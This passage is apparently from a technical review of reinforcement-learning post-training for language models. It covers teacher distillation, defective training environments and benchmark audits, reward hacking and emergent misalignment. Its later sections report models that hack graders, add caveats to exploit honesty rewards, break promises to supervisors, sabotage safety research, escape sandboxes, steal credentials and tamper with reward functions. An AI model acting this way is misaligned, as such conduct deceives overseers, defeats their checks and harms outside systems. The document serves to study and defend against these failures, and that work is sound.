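Forward KL worked best in these runs, even though the student generated all the text. It raised one AIME score from 36.7 to 43.9, while reverse KL raised it only to 37.5. The direction of the KL divergence can therefore be chosen separately from which model generates the outputs.

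In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used feedback from the environment. After a program fails, their teacher's prompt includes the error message or failed test, along with a successful attempt from the same group if there is one. In one example, the student writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that n should not be included. With that feedback in the prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the program that sets the end of the range, while the probabilities of most other tokens hardly change.

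Trained this way, Qwen3-8B solved 48.8 percent of recent LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO and 27.9 percent before training. It reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Hübotter and colleagues then averaged the token scores into one advantage for the whole answer, as in GRPO. Averaging did worse than keeping the scores separate but still beat GRPO, so part of the gain came from the content of the feedback rather than from scoring each token.

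The method depends on how well the model can use feedback. It helped larger models more, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. The teacher also has to change slowly. Training eventually broke down when the teacher always used the student's latest weights, and the best score in that run was 36.1 percent. Keeping the teacher at the starting weights gave 48.8 percent, and gradually updating it toward the student's weights gave 49.3 percent.

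### A teacher only where every attempt failed

When all the attempts in a group fail, GRPO gets no training signal, but a teacher can still score their tokens. *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) uses a teacher only for those groups and ordinary GRPO for the rest.

For a failed group, the method multiplies the teacher's advantages by the teacher's own success rate on the problem, so a teacher that can't solve it has no influence. It keeps only tokens where the student's prediction is uncertain or differs strongly from the teacher's. It also adds SFT on a correct answer from the teacher, because most of the teacher's advantages on failed attempts are negative and give little guidance towards a solution.

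Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, had these average scores in mathematics:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation alone | 47.67 |
| GRPO | 51.57 |
| GRPO, with distillation on failed groups | 51.37 |
| The same, weighted by the teacher's success rate | 52.69 |
| The same, on selected tokens only | 53.24 |
| The same, with SFT on the teacher's answers | 55.39 |

Simply adding the teacher's scores to GRPO didn't help, and the largest single gain came from the SFT step. With two other pairs of models, the full method beat GRPO by only 1.3 and 2.0 points. The extra computation took about 12 hours on eight GPUs, in a run of roughly two and a half days.

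The weighting by success rate doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a teacher can help on problems it fails. Han and colleagues wanted the student to solve particular hard problems, and a teacher that knows the solution is presumably more useful for that.

### What the method demands

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that these are often unavailable for strong models. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) uses only the teacher's text, asking it for a short solution and then for an expansion of the steps, but this method doesn't score the student's own tokens. Comparing the two models' probabilities directly also requires a shared vocabulary. Full distributions take up a lot of space because each one contains a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which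 is about 152,000 tokens for Beam. Reflection and DeepSeek therefore store the output of the teacher's last layer at each position and recompute the probabilities from it during training.

The teacher also has to be reliable in the situations the student gets into. Song and Zheng warn that a capable teacher can give misleading scores after the student makes a mistake. In an example from Lu's post, the student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan and treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher, which answers the question correctly on its own, gives low probability to the words that begin the wrong approach, but it doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from everything before it.

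A low divergence from the teacher is therefore not evidence that the student completes tasks. Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the teacher gives the text high probability. The student can still drift in unwanted ways. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes students that exploit answer length, and Han and colleagues saw answers suddenly grow longer under plain distillation. Developers need to grade finished tasks with a verifier or another grader not used in the distillation.

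Developers who use several teachers also have to test the student on tasks that combine the teachers' areas. Reflection put hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts to see whether Beam would lose skills learned from one teacher in the setting taught by the other. Beam's reasoning held up, but the models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format.

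## Checking tasks, environments and graders, 2025 to 2026

Developers can test a reward model on answers whose correct order they already know, as in RewardBench 2. An agent's reward depends on the rest of its environment as well as the grader. The task description can omit a requirement, the container can lack a tool, the agent can have access to files it should not see, and the tests can check the wrong thing. Developers have therefore begun to audit whole environments.

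For an article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. The interviewees cared most about resistance to reward hacking, and several said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to make. The company Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so a faulty task can waste more money in compute than it cost to make.

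### Defects in tasks and environments

Some tasks are unsolvable as written. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires the agent to inspect a project's history with git, in a container that has neither git nor the history. Other tasks stop working after release. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. A model trained with GRPO usually learns nothing from an unsolvable task. But if the grader has a loophole, only attempts that exploit it earn a reward.

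Tests that are too narrow can reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make a diagram program read type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another task, the tests check for three bug fixes that the original programmers made together, but the description covers only one of the bugs.

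Tests that are too loose accept wrong work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a patch, found in the data behind an open coding agent, that passed its tests although it loaded only 400 of a program's 589 components. Another passed although it removed two security checks from a login service.

Answers can leak to the agent. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as a team of agents and found that 60 of its 147 environments revealed part of the reference answer, mostly through feedback, metadata or error messages. A copied software project may also contain the later fix in its history. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from that history. Models can also see answers during pretraining. Every frontier model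 OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

An agent can affect real systems if its sandbox, the isolated system in which it works, is misconfigured. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four. The company then searched roughly 481 million, including transcripts from RL, and found no other case as severe.

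Software failures can also look like model failures. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. When the painting took too long to render or the scorer was unavailable, the attempt received a reward of zero. If this happens to one attempt in a group of eight and the rest earn full reward, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, however good the painting was. The project's developer, Sergio Paniego, changed the software to leave such attempts out of training.

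### Audits of agent benchmarks

Most training environments are private, so published audits mainly cover benchmarks. Training and benchmark tasks are often built the same way, with a software project, a description and hidden tests, so they are likely to have similar defects.

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist separates two requirements. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill under test. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

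In 38 percent of the tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer service, the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks that the booking database has not changed. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, so it scored 38 percent, higher than the 35 percent scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs graded correct by 31 percentage points.

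SWE-bench Verified has had the most reviews. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 software repair tasks and kept 500. Epoch AI described the error rate of those 500 as relatively low. Later reviews found many defects, though they counted different things. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8 percent of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to tasks whose existing tests were weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark. Rajan had a model write patches that were meant to pass without solving the problem.

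| Review | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | Patches that passed 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% wrong |
| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches from the 30 leading agents | 19.8% failed stronger tests |
| Rajan | 49 tasks, attacked by Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% of tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference |
| Rajan | The same tasks, attacked by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% of tasks |
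| OpenAI | 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently | 59.4% had flawed tests or descriptions |

OpenAI's figure corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed. Selecting tasks this way is good for finding tests that are too narrow, whereas studies of passing patches find tests that are too loose. Rajan's rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests, and count any difference from the reference. With Sonnet 5.5, the difference affected a case mentioned in the task description on only 21.8 percent of tasks.

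Loose tests had inflated the leading scores. The best agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent under Yu and colleagues' stronger tests. But new tests can also contain errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove added tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9 percent of the repair tests written by a model failed on the reference solution.

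In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. A revision described in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) changed 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

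Engineers repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro to produce V2, the version on which Mehta and Chen measured their software-repair run. According to Rajan, this took 404 hours of their time, or about half an hour for each of the 731 tasks. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches accepted on 100 of the remaining tasks and succeeded on 23.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, had defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) traced nine of these to outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release and eight to time or computing limits too tight for a valid solution. Repairs raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, but Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. Such defects matter more for training than for ranking agents, because the training update uses the reward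 from each task.

Rajan also examined the fine-tuning data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, which consisted of 5,016 attempts that passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference and compared their behaviour with the reference's. Of these, 19.4 percent behaved differently on a case that the task described, but many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A model reviewer judged 6.9 percent of the patches wrong, and other ways of combining two models' reviews gave 6.4 to 10.5 percent. No person checked these labels.

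Audits by AI agents now cover far more tasks than people could review. Wang and colleagues had Claude examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7 percent. The share was 13.2 percent in mathematics and 42.2 percent in safety, where grading is more complicated. These rates are approximate. On three benchmarks with lists of known defects, only 41 to 58 percent of Claude's findings clearly matched a listed defect, although some of the others were probably real defects missing from the lists.

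### Audits during training

Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training, but they found many kinds of defect only once the model was being trained to maximise its reward. They examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days, and by the end of the run they had made 305 fixes in 114 environments. The table lists some of the defects, and one environment can appear in several rows.

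| Defect | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Reference answer or hidden test details shown to the model | 60 |
| Software failures that ended a session | 49 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 |
| High scores for a constant answer | 16 |
| Solution recoverable from files, project history or the network | 14 |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes similar problems in the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview, where the company saw signs of reward hacking in February. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the prompt mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to other environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats to its answers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed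 the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned this behaviour.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide on each one the tools flagged. Defects were accumulating faster than staff could fix or remove them.

Anthropic also found that some runs had trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. The company traced the mistake to several configuration errors in the software that ran the environments.

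In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the software so that every environment and reward had to follow an agreed specification, with safeguards against training on the chain of thought. Meanwhile, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each one had to pass a new review before returning to training.

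The true share of defective environments may have been higher. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. After the sandbox incidents came to light in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and added a classifier that detects attempts to escape. Some of those environments were still paused at the end of August.

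Anthropic suspects that these controls prevented more serious incidents and that the remaining gaps contributed to the ones that occurred. It can't confirm this from the history of its production models, because there was no comparable run without the controls, so it trained a separate model on environments it knew to be hackable.

### A drawing task in which the score rose

A rising reward during training shows that the model is getting better at earning the reward, which may not require the intended skill. In a small example from OpenEnv, an open-source framework for building environments, the model writes code to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, without seeing the result. A program scores the geometry with seven checks, such as whether there are two wheels of similar size at the same height with something above them. A vision model can then judge whether the drawing shows the right animal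 and vehicle.

OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment* reports four GRPO runs of 80 steps, three of them without the judge. The training reward rose in all four. The developers then scored 24 new drawings from each trained model, this time always using the judge as well. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Before training | Trained without the judge (two runs) | Trained with the judge |
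|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry score | 0.374 | 0.619 and 0.643 | 0.321 |
| Judge's score | 0.005 | 0.008 and 0.014 | 0.002 |

Without the judge, the model learned to write valid drawing code and to produce shapes that resembled a bicycle, but it did not learn to draw a bird. The reward did not require a bird, because two equal circles with a bar between them and any shape above earn full marks for geometry. For one set of drawings, the judge used the word "bird" in one description before training and in none afterwards.

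Adding the judge to the reward did not help, because its score was almost always zero. Only 2 of 24 drawings from the untrained model scored above zero. Adding the judge also reduced the weight of the geometry score from 1 to 0.35. The same judge gave scores above zero to 138 of 139 drawings from much stronger models. OpenEnv therefore advises developers to measure how often a judge gives the starting model any credit before they use that judge in training.

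The scorer also misread some correct drawings, for instance when the rider was larger than the wheels. This wasn't visible in the average scores, but the developers noticed it as soon as they looked at the drawings with low scores.

### A checking procedure

Five checks address the defects described above:

1. A reference solution must pass. The developer resets the environment, applies a known solution and grades it, then repeats this regularly in case outside software changes. If no solution exists, someone who has not seen the answer should solve the task with the information and tools that the agent gets.
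2. A null solution must fail. Doing nothing, submitting an empty file and giving the same answer to every test should all score about zero.
3. Regrading must agree. The same finished work should get the same score each time, and a grader that crashes should return no score instead of zero.
4. People must read sampled transcripts, both before training and during it.
5. Held-out tasks must use a different grader from the one used in training.

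The reference check can't reveal tests that are too narrow, because programmers usually wrote those tests for the reference solution. To find them, developers also need correct solutions that work differently from the reference. Tests that reject an empty answer may still accept a plausible wrong one, so Rajan's method of attacking the tests is also useful. However, a patch that passes the tests may be correct, so passing doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. When Rajan did not show the attacker the reference solution, 31 percent of its supposedly wrong patches that passed were the reference fix itself. Running the attacker's patch and the reference fix on the same inputs exposes any difference between them.

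Null solutions often score well when most tests have the same expected result. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, an error was the correct result in 93 percent of the visible tests of one function, so a program that always reports an error would pass all of those. A real program that handles 90 percent of the error cases and 80 percent of the others correctly would pass only 89 percent of the tests. A grader can correct for this by adding the success rates on error cases and other cases, then subtracting 1. The program that always reports an error then scores 0, and the real program scores 0.7.

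Regrading measures a grader's consistency, not its accuracy. OpenEnv's judge gave one drawing the same score eight times in a row, but two judges scored another drawing 0.64 and 0.88.

Random samples of transcripts can miss rare behaviour. If the model exploits a flaw in 1 percent of attempts, 100 transcripts have a 63 percent chance of including an example, and 300 have a 95 percent chance. Zarov and colleagues therefore also examined the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and any large group of sessions with the same score. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions had the score that a constant answer would earn. Given Anthropic's experience with dismissed warnings, a second person should probably review any decision to ignore an alarm.

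The final check matters because a policy can learn the quirks of its training grader. In the drawing task, the geometry score rose 23 times as much as the judge's score in one run and 45 times as much in another. OpenEnv's software now flags runs with such a gap.

Developers also have to repeat the checks after each repair. After Zarov and colleagues removed later fixes from the project histories in one set of software tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions got the published solution over the network instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other sessions.

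## Reward hacking and reward-seeking as reinforcement learning grows

When a training environment has a loophole, the update reinforces every attempt that uses it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes a simple case in single-turn RLVR. The models had to state the rule behind a set of examples, such as "trains with red cars go east." The verifier checked only whether the output gave each example the right label, so the models stopped looking for rules and listed the labels one by one.

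This is reward hacking, and a model can do it without representing its grader. Neither over-optimising a reward model nor GPT-4o's flattery required such a representation, but reward-seeking does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an odd number, but the prompt also contains data about a grader that rewards even ones. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 gave an even number.

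A model can hack without seeking reward, out of habit, because the same trick was rewarded in training, and it can seek reward without hacking. If the grader is sound, a reward-seeking model produces the same outputs as a model that pursues the intended task, so further training on sound tasks can't separate them. They differ when nobody is grading, or when the reward-seeking model believes that the grader rewards something the developers don't want. Højmark and colleagues add that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests because they are graded. Penalising its misbehaviour may only teach it what graders reward in that setting.

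### From a narrow fault to broad misalignment

Supervised fine-tuning alone can spread a bad trait from one task to others, a pattern now known as emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time when asked a set of unrelated questions. In answers listed in the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and its ideas for making money involved theft and violence. Training on the same code had no such effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned from what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

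In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking in RL could do the same. They told a model about some exploits, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it with RL on vulnerable coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. The model learned to use the exploits and became misaligned on all their tests, which covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to be aligned. When it worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

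Some of this behaviour may have come from training on text about misalignment. An annotated copy of *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) includes evidence that earlier alignment papers influenced the model. The model's reasoning about its goals contained words typical of those papers, particularly when the prompt had described the exploits.

In a larger experiment in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model left its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never made such attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed that it was trying to satisfy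 the grader or get a high score.

However, the model appeared aligned when no grader was visible. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but according to Astral Codex Ten, it stopped refusing such requests when the prompt said its answer would be graded. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode. The misalignment was therefore narrower than in Betley and colleagues' experiment, but harder to detect because ordinary alignment tests showed little sign of it.

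### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on different sets of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the difference in their behaviour showed how much the beliefs affected it.

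Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler. But many of the stated preferences were false and implausible, so the model might not have believed them, or it might have recognised the prompt as a test.

The checkpoints came from an o3 training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor to be honest and can finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

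| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so its behaviour changed because it believed the grader favoured honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than it had originally. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty more salient, which would make the differences between rates more informative than the rates themselves.

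They also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. Sensitivity to the grader's supposed preferences tended to rise over the training run, by amounts that varied between evaluations. As a control, they used documents that contrasted two other authorities, such as users and developers, because later checkpoints might have absorbed all documents more readily. Sensitivity changed comparatively little in that case.

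Training a model to hack also increased its reward-seeking. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Reading the model's reasoning would have missed some of the reward-seeking. On tests aimed at this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. Behavioural tests can also fail, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style.

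### Experiments that found less

Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment using open models and programming-contest problems. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report that the models hacked consistently but became misaligned only in some runs. Even in the most affected cases, the rate of misaligned behaviour averaged about 4 to 12 percent and varied a lot between random seeds. A KL penalty made the reasoning less faithful to what the model did. Misalignment was more common without the penalty, when the model reasoned openly about the hack.

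In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment in models that had learned to reward hack. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on a varied set of hackable coding environments without telling the models about the exploits beforehand, through documents or otherwise. Both learned to hack, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. The trained models also hacked more often than the original models in environments they had never seen. Yet misalignment stayed close to zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests, except on one where the original Kimi already misbehaved at times.

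Fine-tuning the two models on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done, produced broad misalignment, so they were not immune to it. They also did not exploit every opportunity. They often tried one trick and gave up, or never looked for the file that would have shown how the environment computed the reward. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that RL had taught the models a collection of tricks and some inclination to use them, but no general drive to maximise reward.

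They also caution that their training may have been too short or too narrow. Nearly all the environments involved software, and Kimi was hard to train. However, negative results may be underreported. One commenter on their post describes several private attempts to produce broad misalignment by teaching reward hacking, which failed and were not published.

There is less contrary evidence on reward-seeking, and it is newer. On 4 December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to replicate Højmark and colleagues' result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The attempt did not find the effect. This was a course project on one family of models, but the code, documents and outputs are public, so others can check it.

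### Model size, task type and the amount of RL

The experiments on broad misalignment differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Models | How they learned to hack | Misalignment beyond graded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | An Anthropic model | Documents or prompts about exploits, then RL | On all tests |
| Qi and colleagues | An Opus-class model | RL in 80 hackable production environments | Little or none |
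| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | Documents or prompts about exploits, then RL | In some runs |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 | RL only | Almost none |

Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was among the most misaligned in Golechha and colleagues' experiments, while Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, showed no increase. But a larger model can do more damage once it starts to pursue reward, because it can carry out the long sequences of actions in Qi and colleagues' simulations.

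Documents about exploits may prepare a model to treat hacking as a trait of a bad character. That would explain why Yudelson and Ivanov, who used no such documents, found so little misalignment. But MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment when they only mentioned the exploits in the prompt. A prompt might have a similar effect to the documents, but allowing for that makes the explanation harder to test. Commenters on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggest instead that Claude models behave more consistently across contexts, so a change in one context spreads further.

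The type of task probably affects how far hacking spreads. Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked much more often in software tasks, which resembled their training, than in other tasks. Qi and colleagues' model behaved badly in any task that looked graded, including ethical questions when the prompt presented them that way. Both results are consistent with a model learning how to act in graded tasks, but they differ in how wide a range of situations the model treats as graded.

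The amount of RL is a plausible reason why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results, since Olmo 3 almost certainly had far less of it. Olmo 3 also went through preference training before RLVR, whereas the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. More RL does change Olmo 3 in a related way. Two versions of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model differ only in about three additional weeks of RLVR, and statements that it is being tested appear roughly twice as often in the later version's output. A replication that measured reward-seeking at many points in a much longer open run would help settle whether the amount of RL explains the difference.

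### How a trait spreads with the reward

Most of these explanations assume that RL can make a trait more common even when nobody intended to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive when this happens. Let $s(y)$ measure how strongly an output $y$ shows some trait, and let $\omega(y)$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

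$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. The second term covers changes in an output's trait score. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, because a flattering answer remains flattering whichever checkpoint produced it. Such a trait therefore becomes more common if the outputs that show it gain probability on average.

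Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task, and 20 of them end with a long summary. The reward is 1 if the tests pass. The summary doesn't affect the tests, but careful attempts are more likely to include one.

| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With summary | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Without summary | 28 | 52 | 80 |

The covariance between reward and the presence of a summary is $0.12-0.20\times0.40=0.04$. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by 1.15 and that of every failing attempt by 0.90. The share of attempts with a summary becomes $0.12\times1.15+0.08\times0.90=0.21$, an increase of one percentage point. This increase equals the difference between the two multipliers times the covariance, $0.25\times0.04=0.01$. If summaries had been equally common among passing and failing attempts, their share would not have changed.

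If the update only reweights existing attempts, this process stops once every attempt passes. Summaries then appear in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30 percent.

The same calculation shows why unsolvable tasks are harmful. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 1 passes by using a loophole and 39 pass honestly. Reweighting can raise the loophole's share to at most 1 in 40. If no honest attempt can pass, the loophole's share rises to 100 percent. A real network also shares its weights across tasks, so what it learns on unsolvable tasks can carry over to solvable ones.

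Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10 to 90 percent, and measured how often a wrong suggestion swayed the model on 512 other questions. When at least half of the training suggestions had been right, the trained models followed almost every wrong one.

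Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured change. Because the equation is an identity that holds for any update, the match mainly shows that a limited number of samples is enough to estimate the covariance. Following the suggestion also earned reward directly, because a model that can't do the arithmetic scores twice as high by following a suggestion that is right half the time as it would by guessing.

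The equation can explain a change only after it happens, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model's probabilities after the update. Reflection tried to forecast changes in its Beam model. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the logarithm of a behaviour's weight grows with each batch in proportion to the average advantage of the attempts that show it. In the example above, GRPO's average advantage is +0.41 for attempts with a summary and −0.10 for the others. Reflection measured how common each behaviour was after SFT, estimated its advantage under the planned reward and fitted one learning constant to a single run. This predicted behaviour after RL more accurately than prevalence after SFT alone. The team used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes that reduced formulaic answers and unnecessary formatting.

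Two related proposals address when a trait such as reward-seeking should spread during training. Redwood Research, a safety research group, first described the idea informally in its behavioural selection model. In that model, a pattern of thought becomes common if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, though its starting probability also affects the result. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. This mathematical framework, which they tested on several RL pipelines, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to help developers identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait and remove it.

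The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a run splits 10,000 updates evenly among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 updates if there are 10 environments, but only 10 if there are 1,000. A strategy that helps everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards, gets all 10,000 in both cases. General skills such as careful testing do too, so variety doesn't favour reward-seeking alone.

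*Physics of RL* reports a similar result in a toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. The boundary between runs where it becomes dominant and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires the same proportional increase in variety. This seems to conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's suggestion that their varied environments taught separate tricks instead of a general disposition. But nearly all their environments were about software, so they may have had too little variety to test the prediction.

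### Remedies and their limits

**Repaired environments.** If hacking never earns a reward, training does not reinforce it. Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its environments was meant to stop hacking from being rewarded. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic reports that the kind of biased reasoning found in them has decreased across its production models, and suggests that better training environments are the reason. It found no single root cause, and its tests before release had given no warning. Qi and colleagues also expect the problem to grow, because more capable models find loopholes that their developers overlooked.

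Developers can also detect hacks during training and penalise them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares several such methods against changes to the prompt, using Qwen3-4B in two deliberately flawed environments, one for coding and one for medical conversations. Models trained with the best methods performed about as well as models trained without the flaw. This result depends on a detector that catches the hacks, and penalising only detected hacks can favour those the detector misses.

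**Inoculation prompting** is meant to limit what a model learns from hacking, on the assumption that some hacking will occur. During training, the prompt tells the model that exploiting the environment is acceptable. Hacking is then no longer disobedience, which should break its link to broader misalignment. Betley and colleagues' security-class examples worked in a similar way. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, changing one line of the prompt reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still hacked in more than 99 percent of cases.

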